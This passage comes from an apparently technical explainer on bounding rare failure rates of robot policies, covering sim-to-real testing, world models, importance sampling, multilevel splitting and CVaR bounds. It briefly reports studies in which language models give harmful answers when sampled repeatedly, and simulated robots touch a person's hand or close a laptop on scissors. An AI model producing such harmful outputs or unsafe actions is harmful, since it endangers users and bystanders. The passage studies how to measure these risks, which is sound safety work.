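| Diffusion policy trained to pick up a tomato | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

Each test used 60 pairs. For the diffusion policy, 700 more simulated evaluations reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. For π0 with four starting positions, the researchers reused simulated objects to reach 50,000 evaluations, but the interval had stopped shrinking by about 5,000. The remaining uncertainty is about the simulator's error, and only more pairs can reduce it. The third test left out the hardest starting position, and the simulator could not predict the smaller differences that remained.

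A variant called PPI++ gives the simulated results less weight when they correlate poorly with the real ones. But testers have to estimate the correlation from the same few pairs. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors in this estimate can make the result worse than one from the real trials alone. For normally distributed data with *n* pairs, PPI++ helps only if the true correlation is above 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.13 for 60 pairs and 0.24 for 20.

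*X4Val* (2026) trains a model to predict real results, so it does not need matched pairs and can use real data from an earlier version of the policy. However, according to Chen and Weng's *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), *X4Val*'s guarantee holds only for large samples.

### When the paired trials contain no unsafe events

SureSim's experiments estimated average task scores, which vary from trial to trial, but unsafe events may not appear at all. Suppose testers run 300 pairs with no unsafe event, real or simulated, and then a million more simulated episodes, also with none. The real and simulated results match in every pair, so the standard deviation of the differences is zero, and the calculation in the example above gives an interval of zero width. This is wrong because 300 clean pairs can easily miss a danger that exists only on the real robot.

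A valid calculation must bound the rate of episodes that are unsafe on the real robot but safe in the simulator. With 300 clean pairs, the upper bound on that rate is 0.99%, the same as the 300 real trials would give by themselves. The combined bound is slightly worse, because part of the 5% error probability has to cover the simulated sample. If a tenth of it is used for that, as SureSim suggests for one version of its method, the bound is 1.03%.

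PPI++ does no better. When the real trials contain no unsafe event, the estimated covariance between real and simulated results is zero. PPI++ therefore gives the simulated results no weight and uses only the real trials.

A simulator that produces too many unsafe episodes can widen the interval further. If 2% of simulated episodes are unsafe, including 6 of the 300 paired with real trials, and none of the real trials are, the corrected estimate is still zero. But the differences between paired outcomes now vary, which raises the approximate upper bound to 1.3%.

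For rare events, simulation narrows the interval only if more than half of the simulated unsafe episodes are also unsafe on the real robot. Testers need real unsafe events to check this, and at a rate of 1 in 100,000, they would need about a million real trials to see ten. They will learn more from paired trials if they measure something common, such as how often the robot passes close to a person with a hot pan.

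Chen and Weng instead use a set of simulators to suggest how much to bet. Their method otherwise works like the earlier betting example. Only real outcomes change the tester's money, so the interval is valid even when the simulators are poor, although poor simulators lead to poor bets and a wide interval. In their experiments, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those from competing methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

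Even this method can't improve on the zero-failure bound when no trial fails. The largest possible bet against a failure rate of 1% multiplies the money by 1/0.99 after each successful trial, so reaching 20 times the starting money takes 299 successful trials, the same number the zero-failure bound requires.

### Testing policies in learned world models

Matching a conventional simulator to real camera images can take months of expert work. One alternative is a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see next from the current images and the robot's movements. The policy chooses an action based on the predicted images, the model predicts the images that would follow, and the process repeats without a physical robot.

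Google DeepMind tested this approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to a two-armed robot and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. The test covered five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged each eight-second video as a success or failure. The model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

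The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, distractors and backgrounds to the scenes, then built the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that having to handle unfamiliar objects would hurt performance most and distractors least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86.

A later world model did better still. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each in the same 90 sessions. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats such agreement as the main goal for a world model that evaluates policies.

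Correlation between predicted and real rates is the wrong measure of whether a world model can help bound a rate. Suppose three policies have real unsafe-event rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, and a world model predicts 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. The correlation and ranking are perfect, but every prediction is ten times too low. A developer could use this model to choose the safest policy, but not to decide whether that policy is safe enough.

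### Failures that world models miss

Many world models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, and they tend to predict success even when the robot should fail. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction specified that a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a video of the robot lifting it cleanly.

*DreamTrue* (2026) measures this bias on three simulated two-armed tasks. The trend line for the baseline models implies that a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time. DreamTrue's own model nearly removed the bias and cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. That error is still about 70 times a target rate of 1 in 1,000. DeepMind's results showed the opposite bias, with predicted success too low, so testers can't assume that a world model will underestimate success.

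*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce the way policies fail. Its main comparison used a conventional simulator as the reference, with 20 tasks and five policies, and it also included tests of a real G1 humanoid on two tasks. It separated planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. In the main comparison, the models' predicted frequencies of these failures were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, while repeating the reference runs gave a difference of only 6 points.

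Predicting success rates well did not help much with predicting failures. The model whose predictions correlated best with success rates, at 0.60, had a correlation of only 0.05 for the stage of the task at which policies failed.

For rare failures, the most worrying result is that world models usually understate the effect of small changes to a scene. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar conditions between which a policy's success rate changed sharply, and the world models understated the change in 95% of comparisons. When a bottle was turned another 20 degrees, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Two of the seven models predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points, four predicted a rise, and one predicted no change.

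### Safety failures in the Veo tests

All of these comparisons concern task success and failure. DeepMind's team also looked for unsafe behaviour in scenes where the danger depended on what the policy did. Given the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. Told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors still in the way, which could have broken the screen. The team then recreated both scenes with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour on the real robot.

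These examples illustrate safety failures but do not measure their rate. The team did not report how many scenes it tried, how many looked unsafe, or how often a scene that looked safe in the model turned out to be unsafe on the robot. The last figure matters most for an upper bound, because simulation alone would miss those failures. The team also chose the scenes for their hazards, so even a full count would not give the rate in ordinary use. The replicated examples give developers specific faults to fix, and the team found them without first putting anyone's hand near the robot.

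## Finding rare failures and estimating how often they occur

If a policy fails in 1 of every 100,000 runs, almost every randomly chosen run will contain no failure, even in a simulator. Testers can find failures sooner by testing risky conditions more often, as DeepMind's team did, but they then have to correct for that oversampling to estimate the real failure rate.

### Why a count of found failures is not a rate

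Falsification is a search for any failure. For a kitchen robot, a search algorithm might vary the layout, the lighting and a simulated person's movements, keeping the changes that bring a hot pan closer to the person, until the pan touches them. One collision proves that the policy can fail and gives developers a failure to reproduce and fix.

The share of attempts that end in failure during a search depends on the search algorithm as much as on the policy. If 200 of 500 attempts end in a collision, a better algorithm might cause 400 with the same policy weights. The count also doesn't show how likely the collisions are in deployment. They might all require a person to lunge at the robot just as the lights fail, or they might need only a wet pan handle, which is far more common. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticise this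 kind of search, called falsification, for ignoring likelihood and say it often returns exotic scenarios that don't help developers decide what to fix first.

An unsuccessful search doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate either. The zero-failure bound of 3/*n* requires *n* trials drawn at random from the operating distribution, but a search algorithm's trials aren't random. It could spend 10,000 attempts adjusting the lighting, which would reveal almost nothing about failures caused by wet handles.

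### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the weighting in stratified testing from a few listed conditions to everything that varies between episodes. Let *x* stand for all of this, including the layout, the people and the instruction. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of *x* in the operating distribution and *f*(*x*) the chance that the policy fails in it. The failure rate is the sum of *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all *x*. If testers draw their episodes from another distribution, *q*(*x*), they can multiply and divide each term by *q*(*x*):

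rate = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

The right-hand side is an average over episodes drawn from *q*, in which each failure counts as its weight, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), instead of 1. If wet handles occur in 1% of real episodes and 50% of test episodes, a failure with a wet handle counts as 1/50. Testers add up the weights of all the failures and divide by the number of test episodes. The result is correct on average as long as *q* gives some probability to every situation in which the policy could fail.

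In principle, one choice of *q* gives the exact rate from a single run. This *q* selects only episodes that fail, in the same proportions as in real use, so every failure has a weight equal to the true rate. But as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), testers would already need to know the rate to construct it. They can still aim for a *q* that makes failures common in the test and makes no type of failure much rarer, relative to the others, than it is in real use.

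A poor choice of *q* can make the estimate worse than ordinary sampling. Suppose a condition makes up 1% of real use and the policy fails in 3% of those episodes, which adds 0.0003 to the true failure rate. The testers don't suspect this condition and include it in only 1 in 100,000 runs, so each failure under it has a weight of 1,000. A test of 10,000 runs has a 99.7% chance of missing these failures entirely, which makes the estimate too low by 0.0003. If the test does find one, that single failure adds 1,000/10,000, or 0.1, to the estimate. The estimate is correct when averaged over many tests, but almost every individual test gives a wrong value.

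In extreme cases, the estimate has infinite variance. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) shows how automatic fitting can cause this. When the conditions follow a bell curve, the fitting procedure may choose a much narrower curve centred on the known failures. The narrow curve falls towards zero so quickly away from its centre that the weights grow without limit. Lorek and colleagues prevent this by requiring each part of the fitted distribution to have more than half the variance of the original, but they caution that a finite variance can still be too large for a fixed number of runs.

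### Keeping some runs ordinary

A defensive mixture limits the weights more directly. Testers draw a share α of their runs from an aimed distribution *s*(*x*) and the rest from the operating distribution. The weight becomes

*p*(*x*) / [α*s*(*x*) + (1 − α)*p*(*x*)] ≤ 1/(1 − α)

The limit holds because the denominator is never smaller than (1 − α)*p*(*x*). If half the runs are aimed, no failure can count as more than two failures. The unsuspected condition from the last example would then make up at least 0.5% of runs, or 50 in 10,000. Those runs would produce 1.5 failures on average, and each would raise the estimate by at most 0.0002 instead of 0.1.

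Suppose a robot carries hot pans, and in 1 episode in 1,000 somebody comes through the kitchen door as the robot passes. The robot spills on them in 30% of those episodes and never fails otherwise, so its true failure rate is 0.0003. Testers have 10,000 runs and can stage the doorway situation in half of them.

| | Ordinary sampling | Half the runs aimed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with somebody in the doorway | 10 | 5,005 |
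| Expected failures | 3 | about 1,500 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 1/500.5 |
| Average estimate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Relative standard error | 58% | 2.4% |

The weight is 1/500.5 because the doorway situation makes up 0.1% of real episodes but 50.05% of test episodes. Without the weights, the testers would report a failure rate of 15%, about 500 times too high. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.9 million runs to match the precision of the aimed test.

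As with stratified testing, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed shares of real use. If somebody comes through the door twice as often as assumed, the true rate is 0.0006, but the testers still report 0.0003 with a standard error of 2.4%.

### Finding the dangerous region

In the doorway example, the testers knew which conditions to focus on. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) combines importance sampling with a search for the dangerous region. The method starts with a set of initial conditions that engineers believe are safe, usually based on a simplified model, and uses a more realistic simulator to bound how often the system fails from those conditions.

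The search uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untested points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It works in a loop:

1. Run the simulator at a few starting conditions and record which ones fail.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the results.
3. Usually, choose the next starting condition where the model is uncertain and its prediction is close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Occasionally, choose one at random, in case there is a separate group of failures elsewhere.
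4. Run the simulator there, update the model and repeat.

When the search ends, the researchers draw a simple shape around the predicted failures. Sampling evenly inside this shape becomes the aimed part of a defensive mixture. They then calculate the bound from a new set of runs drawn from the mixture. The search runs can't count towards the bound because the algorithm chose each one based on earlier results.

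### A precise estimate and a loose bound

The Clopper-Pearson bound works for plain counts but not for weighted failures, so Dietrich and colleagues derive another. Let *N* be the number of runs, *Z* the weighted estimate of the rate, *V* the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, and β the allowed error probability. Their upper bound is

*Z* + √(2*V* ln(2/β)/*N*) + [7 ln(2/β) / (3(*N* − 1))] × 1/(1 − α)

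(The theorem as printed puts the last term under the square root, but the proof shows it belongs outside.) The middle term accounts for the variation seen in the results. The last term accounts for failures the runs may have missed, each of which could have a weight as high as 1/(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, ln(2/β) is ln(40), or 3.69, so the last term is at least 8.6/*N*, however few runs are aimed. If half are aimed, it doubles to 17.2/*N*. For the 10,000 runs in the doorway example, the bound is

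0.0003 + 0.00002 + 0.00172 = about 0.002

That is nearly seven times the estimate. If ordinary sampling produced the expected three failures in 10,000 runs, the Clopper-Pearson bound would be about 0.0008. The aimed test therefore estimates the rate far more precisely but gives a weaker guarantee.

Both results are right because they rest on different assumptions. The standard error of 2.4% describes how much the estimate would vary between tests if the doorway were the only hazard, while the bound has to hold even if there are others. Only the 5,000 ordinary runs provide evidence about the rest of the robot's work, and they have a 5% chance of missing a hazard that causes failures at a rate of 0.0006. Such a hazard would raise the true rate to 0.0009, three times the estimate.

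The rest of the gap arises because the formula has to work for any pattern of weights up to the limit. In a case this simple, testers can get a tighter bound by bounding the two parts separately. With 97.5% confidence for each, the doorway contributes at most 0.00031 and everything else at most 0.00074, for a total of about 0.001. This is still above the 0.0008 from ordinary sampling, because that method would have used all 10,000 runs on the full range of conditions.

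Dietrich and colleagues' bound becomes the tighter one in larger tests. The table uses the expected number of failures for each test size.

| Runs | Bound with half the runs aimed | Bound from ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00204 | 0.00078 |
| 100,000 | 0.00048 | 0.00041 |
| 1 million | 0.00032 | 0.00033 |

In this example, the two bounds cross at about 350,000 runs. If neither kind of test finds a failure, ordinary sampling always gives the lower bound, because 3/*N* is less than 8.6/*N*. To support a target of 1 in 100,000, aimed testing needs at least 860,000 runs for the 8.6/*N* term alone, while ordinary sampling needs 300,000 runs without a failure. Aimed testing is therefore most useful for measuring a hazard that testers have already found and for checking whether a fix has worked.

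### Cruise control and a quadrotor

Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on two simulated systems. In the first, a car had to brake without hitting the car ahead. Engineers had calculated a set of supposedly safe combinations of speed and distance for braking at 8 metres per second squared, but in the test the car braked at only 3 metres per second squared. The failures lay in a small region along the edge of this set. An ordinary simulation of 100 million runs put the true failure rate at 0.00845. With the new method, each tenfold increase in the number of runs cut the gap between the bound and the true rate about tenfold, compared with about threefold for ordinary sampling. Changing the share of aimed runs made hardly any difference.

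The second system was a quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone, that had to stay within a range of heights for five seconds. Its true failure rate was about 0.0137. The method gave an upper bound of 0.0138, and ordinary sampling gave 0.0143. Both bounds used a million runs and 99.9999% confidence. The search had missed some of the failures, so the researchers aimed only 15% of the runs at the searched region. The other 85% could still find failures outside it.

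These results show that the bound can be tight, but both systems failed in about 1% of runs, a thousand times the 1-in-100,000 rate that matters to a fleet. Each system's starting state could also be described with a few numbers (12 for the quadrotor). A kitchen can't be described so briefly, and a model that predicts failures from camera images and instructions would need far more data.

DNV, an assurance company that employs one of the researchers, explains the method for safety assessors in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The company describes the guarantee as conditional on the operating distribution and on how well the simulator matches the real system.

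### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling needs a sampling distribution that makes failures more common, which is hard to construct when no run has failed yet. Multilevel splitting instead approaches failures in stages, which requires a score for how close each run came to failing, such as the shortest distance between a hot pan and a person. The method dates from work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020).

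Norden and colleagues give a version that sets its own levels. With 1,000 runs per stage, it could work like this for the hot pan:

1. Simulate 1,000 episodes from the operating distribution and sort them by shortest distance.
2. Find the distance that separates the most dangerous 10% from the rest. Suppose it is 50 cm.
3. Discard the other 900 episodes and replace them with copies of the dangerous 100.
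4. Make small random changes to each copy, such as when the person turns round, and simulate it again. Accept or reject each change by a rule that keeps the distance below 50 cm and preserves how common the conditions are in real use.
5. Sort the episodes again and find the next level, perhaps 30 cm. Repeat until the level reaches contact.

The estimated probability of contact is the product of the shares that passed each level. If contact is the fifth level and 10% passed each time, the estimate is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, even though no level required observing an event rarer than 1 in 10.

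If the episodes in each stage were independent, the relative standard error would be about 21%. Splitting would need about 37,000 runs to reach that error, with ten changes to each copy, while ordinary sampling would need 2.2 million. The real error is larger because copies of the same episode resemble one another. Splitting's advantage grows as the event gets rarer. For an event that occurs once in 10 billion runs, splitting needs ten such stages instead of five, while ordinary sampling needs 100,000 times as many runs.

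For robots with long episodes, it may be better to copy a dangerous run only up to a branching point and simulate a new continuation from there. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) does this for self-driving cars. The simulator must be able to restart from the middle of an episode, which isn't possible in a physical kitchen.

Splitting can miss failures that the score doesn't signal in advance. A robot that pours bleach into a drinking glass may never bring anything hot or sharp near a person, so a score based on that distance would discard the episode in the first stage. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples and how freely the random changes move between situations limit which types of failure the method finds. The estimate is unbiased, but it can still be too low in a particular test, and it isn't an upper confidence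 bound.

### Early tests on driving software

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method, an adaptive form of importance sampling, to a complete learned driving system. The method simulates a batch of traffic scenes, selects the most dangerous (typically 1% to 20%), shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. On a simulated motorway, this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. Even a 20-fold increase is modest if the target failure rate is 1 in 100,000 or lower.

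A year later, Norden and colleagues used multilevel splitting on OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that includes learned perception. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles of simulated highway driving, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods needed.

That figure is hard to reconcile with OpenPilot's record on the road. The system had already driven more than 10 million miles, which would mean about 8,000 failures at one per 1,250 miles, but Norden and colleagues noted a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Human drivers supervise the system and may have prevented most accidents. The simulation may also have been harsher than real traffic. The study shows that splitting can greatly reduce the computation needed, but it doesn't establish OpenPilot's real failure rate.

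### Failures from the policy's own random choices

The differences between runs discussed so far come mostly from the situation, but many policies also choose their actions partly at random. Some VLAs sample actions one token at a time, as a language model samples words, while others turn random noise into a motion. Such a policy can handle a scene safely 9,999 times and fail on the next attempt with the same objects and instruction. Running many scenes once each will estimate the overall rate, but it won't show which scenes have this risk.

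Sampling a language model repeatedly can reveal failures that a single attempt misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it sampled 10,000 answers per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

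Developers can remove this source of variation by making the policy always choose its most likely action. The policy may then perform worse, and it will still fail in any scene where that action is dangerous.

Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling to estimate the rate of harmful answers to each request. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude.

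### Why weights become unstable over long episodes

The same approach could in principle work for a robot. Testers would alter the policy to make dangerous actions more likely, run it in a simulator, and weight the failures. The probability of an episode is the policy's probability of choosing each action multiplied by the probability of each response from the surroundings. The surroundings respond to a given action in the same way under either policy, so the response probabilities cancel in the weight. This leaves the product, over every step, of the original policy's probability of choosing the action divided by the altered policy's probability of choosing it.

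Small differences between the policies at each step compound, as they do in SPoRt's bound. Suppose the original policy chooses between two motions with probabilities of 55% and 45%, and the altered policy chooses each half the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9, so the weights spread out rapidly even though their average stays at 1.

| Actions in the episode | Median weight | Independent runs that 10,000 weighted runs are worth |
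|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 8,200 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 3,700 |
| 600 | 0.05 | 26 |

The last column is the effective sample size, here 10,000 divided by 1.01^*T* for an episode of *T* actions. At 600 actions, most episodes have almost no weight and a few largely determine the estimate. If none of those few occurs in the test, the estimate will probably be too low, and the error won't be visible in the observed weights.

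A defensive mixture helps if testers choose between the original and altered policies once per episode. The weight of the whole episode then can't exceed 1/(1 − α), where α is the probability of choosing the altered policy. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models' probabilities at every step. With equal shares, each step can multiply the weight by at most 2, so the limit after ten steps is 1,024. They also switch back to the original model partway through an answer, after which each step multiplies the weight by exactly 1. For a robot, this would mean altering the policy only during the few seconds when a mistake is most likely to begin.

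Another option is to change the policy's behaviour only in states close to failure. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a sampling distribution that depends on the current state in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. They report that it gives more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling and earlier importance-sampling methods on four systems that act over many steps.

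### Estimating events as rare as one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) present the most ambitious recent method, Iterative Unalignment, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They want to estimate risks such as an AI agent deleting an important database, but have so far tested the method only on text.

The method trains a copy of the language model to produce the rare event more often. The event is too rare to learn from directly, so training uses a substitute score that changes smoothly, such as the average log-probability of a target word. A penalty discourages the copy from moving too far from the original at each step, and the algorithm strengthens the penalty when the sample weights become too uneven. After training, testers draw fresh samples from the copy and weight them as before.

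In the main tests, the event was a particular word, such as "Sorceress", appearing in a story that began "Once upon a time". These events have little to do with safety, but their estimated rates can be checked accurately. The model gives a probability for every possible next word, so Yang and colleagues could calculate reliable reference rates without waiting for the word to appear, even for events as rare as 1 in a billion.

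In tests on 50-token stories, the method estimated the rates of events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. It needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Training the copy took another 38,400 samples. Even with that training included, ordinary sampling took about 950 times as much compute as the method. These results come from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million weights. On ten-token stories, the method needed roughly four times as many samples for Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion weights, as for GPT-2 Small.

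The gain was much smaller for more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, the method needed one-eleventh as much computation as ordinary sampling for the rarest combination, which had a probability of about 4 in a million. For a combination with a probability of 8 in 100,000, it needed nearly twice as much computation as ordinary sampling. A robot accident often requires several things to go wrong together, so it probably resembles these events more than the appearance of one word.

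An estimate that is accurate to within a factor of ten can distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but it isn't an upper confidence bound. For a fleet that runs 200,000 episodes a day, an estimate of 1 in a million could mean anything from one event every 50 days to two events a day. Yang and colleagues also stress that you can't tell from the observed weights whether the copy has missed some routes to the event. If it has, the estimate is likely to be too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

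Several things are missing before testers could apply this method to robots:

- **Varied situations.** The method holds the input fixed and estimates the chance of an event for that input. For a robot, testers would have to combine it with sampling of scenes and instructions.
- **Action probabilities.** The weights require the exact probability of each action under both policies. A policy that samples action tokens provides this, but one that turns noise into a motion usually doesn't. For that kind of policy, testers might be able to alter and reweight the noise instead.
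- **Longer episodes.** The longest test used 50 tokens. A 40-second robot task can involve 600 actions, and some VLAs use several tokens for each.
- **A training signal for physical harm.** The log-probability of a word is easy to calculate and raise. A score for "about to spill hot oil on a child" has to connect the policy's choices to their physical consequences, and it must cover every important way the spill can happen.
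- **Reference rates.** Yang and colleagues say that even for language models, realistic failures lack known rates against which to check an estimate. For a robot failure at 1 in 10 million, an ordinary simulation would need about a billion episodes to pin down the rate to within 10%.

Testers would also have to run a policy that they had deliberately made more dangerous. They can do that in a simulator or on a robot in a work cell with no people inside, but not in a family's kitchen while people are there.

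## Bounding how bad the worst cases are

To bound severity, testers record a measure of severity in every episode, such as the highest contact force, and study its largest values. The rate of unsafe events isn't enough because events can differ in how bad they are, even within one severity class.

### Quantile, CVaR and maximum

Suppose a robot works for 200 episodes beside a dummy fitted with force sensors, and testers record the peak contact force in each episode. The table lists the ten highest forces. The eleventh highest is 50 newtons.

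| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force (N) | 240 | 180 | 150 | 130 | 110 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 65 | 55 |

A quantile, called value at risk in finance, is the value that a stated share of episodes does not exceed. The 95% quantile here is 50 N, because 190 of the 200 episodes stayed at or below it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average value in a stated worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst 5%. Here that is the average of the ten forces in the table, 120 N. The maximum is 240 N.

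If the hardest blow had been 2,400 N instead of 240 N, the quantile would still be 50 N, but the CVaR would rise to 336 N and the maximum to 2,400 N. A quantile doesn't depend on how severe the cases beyond it are. CVaR is the average of those cases, so a single extreme one can have little effect on it when the average covers many episodes. For example, the worst 5% of a fleet's 200,000 daily episodes is 10,000 episodes, and one disabling injury would hardly change their average.

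### What the worst observed case proves

All three figures describe the 200 episodes in the test, and future episodes may be worse. The highest force seen does give an upper confidence bound, but only on a quantile. Let *q* be the true 98.5th percentile of force:

- Each episode stays at or below *q* with probability 0.985, so all 200 do so with probability 0.985^200, or 4.9%.
- The highest of the 200 forces can be below *q* only if all of them are, so it is at least *q* with 95% confidence.

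In general, the maximum of *n* independent episodes is an upper bound on the quantile at level τ, with confidence 1 − τ^*n*. This is the zero-failure bound in another form, since 1.5% is 3/200. Up to 1.5% of future episodes could exceed 240 N, and the test does not limit by how much. In the fleet of 1,000 robots, 1.5% would be about 3,000 episodes a day.

Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, warn engineers against reading more into the maximum. A repeat test of the same size has a higher maximum half the time. When they drew 1,000 samples of 59 values from a single distribution, the maxima ranged from 22 to 132. More generally, if *n* test episodes and *m* later ones come from the same continuous distribution, the highest value is among the later ones with probability *m*/(*n* + *m*). After a test of 200 episodes, the fleet has a 99.9% chance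 of exceeding the test's maximum on its first day.

In *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) apply the result to simulated robots. They score each run by its safety margin, so the lowest score bounds a quantile of that margin, however complex the robot is. They also computed 360 bounds for three known distributions, using 5,000 samples per bound, and all of them held. But the largest sample can be a loose bound on a lower quantile. For a normal distribution, even the lowest of 30 bounds was 0.78 standard deviations above the 99th percentile.

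### Finite-sample bounds on a quantile and on CVaR

Testers can get a tighter bound on a lower quantile by using one of the next-highest costs instead of the maximum. Under the rule in Vincent and colleagues' 2023 paper, testers sort the *n* costs from lowest to highest and use the *k*th as the bound. Here *k* is the smallest number for which a binomial variable with *n* trials and success probability τ has probability at least 1 − *a* of being at most *k* − 1.

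For the 95th percentile and 200 episodes, *k* is 196, so the upper bound is the fifth-highest force, 110 N. This is more than twice the observed quantile of 50 N. The actual confidence is 97.4%, because using the sixth-highest force would give only 93.8%, below the 95% target. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) traces this kind of limit to Wilks in 1941 and criticises it for being conservative in this way.

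The CVaR bound also needs a ceiling, a cost that no episode can exceed. Vincent and colleagues start from an inequality that limits how far the observed distribution of costs can be from the true one. With 95% confidence, the true share of episodes above any given cost is at most ε higher than the observed share, where

ε = √(ln(20)/(2*n*))

The bound assumes the worst case that fits this limit, in which a share ε of all episodes reaches the ceiling. The highest observed values make up the rest of the worst fraction, and the bound is the average over that whole fraction. The table shows the bound for the worst 5%, assuming that larger tests produce the same forces in the same proportions, so the observed CVaR is 120 N at every test size.

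| Episodes | ε | 95% upper bound on CVaR, ceiling of 500 N | Ceiling of 1,000 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.7% | 500 N | 1,000 N |
| 2,000 | 2.7% | 349 N | 623 N |
| 20,000 | 0.87% | 196 N | 283 N |
| 200,000 | 0.27% | 144 N | 172 N |

With 200 episodes, ε is larger than 5%, so all of the worst 5% of episodes could be at the ceiling. The bound falls below the ceiling only with more than about 600 episodes. For the worst 1 in 100,000 episodes, this would take about 15 billion episodes, whereas bounding the corresponding quantile takes about 300,000.

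An older CVaR bound requires a variable with a continuous distribution and both a lower and an upper limit, according to *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026). Contact force doesn't have a continuous distribution when many episodes have no contact, so the newer kind of bound, which requires only an upper limit, suits it better.

### Where the ceiling can come from

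Suppose two policies behave identically except that the second hits somebody with a force *F* in 1 episode in 100,000. A test of 200 episodes has a 99.8% chance of missing the difference. These hits raise the CVaR of the worst 5% by about *F*/5,000, so a force of a million newtons would add 200 N. If *F* has no upper limit, neither does the CVaR, and no calculation from the test results can rule out an arbitrarily large value. A bound that holds for every possible distribution therefore needs a maximum force that is known independently of the test results.

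Physics can sometimes supply one. In a simple model, a moving arm compresses whatever it hits like a spring. If the arm's moving mass is *m*, the closing speed is *v* and the stiffness of the contact is *k*, setting the kinetic energy equal to the energy stored in the spring gives a peak force of

*F* = *v*√(*km*)

An arm with 5 kg of moving mass, a speed limit of 1 metre per second and a contact stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre can deliver up to 500 N. If the person is moving towards the arm at 1 metre per second, the maximum force doubles to 1,000 N. These are the two ceilings in the table.

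The model leaves out any further push from the motors, so torque needs its own limit. It also doesn't cover a robot that falls over or drops a knife. The speed limit must hold even when the policy misbehaves, so it has to be enforced by the hardware or a separate controller rather than inferred from the policy's record in tests.

If the cost has no physical ceiling, testers can clip it, as Vincent and colleagues suggest, by recording every value above a chosen level as that level. The severity index in *SafeVLA-Bench* does this at 400 N. The resulting bound is valid for the clipped cost, but contacts of 400 N and 4,000 N count as equally bad.

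### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory goes beyond the highest observed cost by assuming that the tail of the distribution has a regular shape. If a threshold is high enough, the amounts by which costs exceed it approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, under fairly mild conditions. The chance that an excess is larger than *x* is then

(1 + ξ*x*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

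The parameter σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ sets how quickly large excesses become rare. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*x*/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail with no upper limit, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

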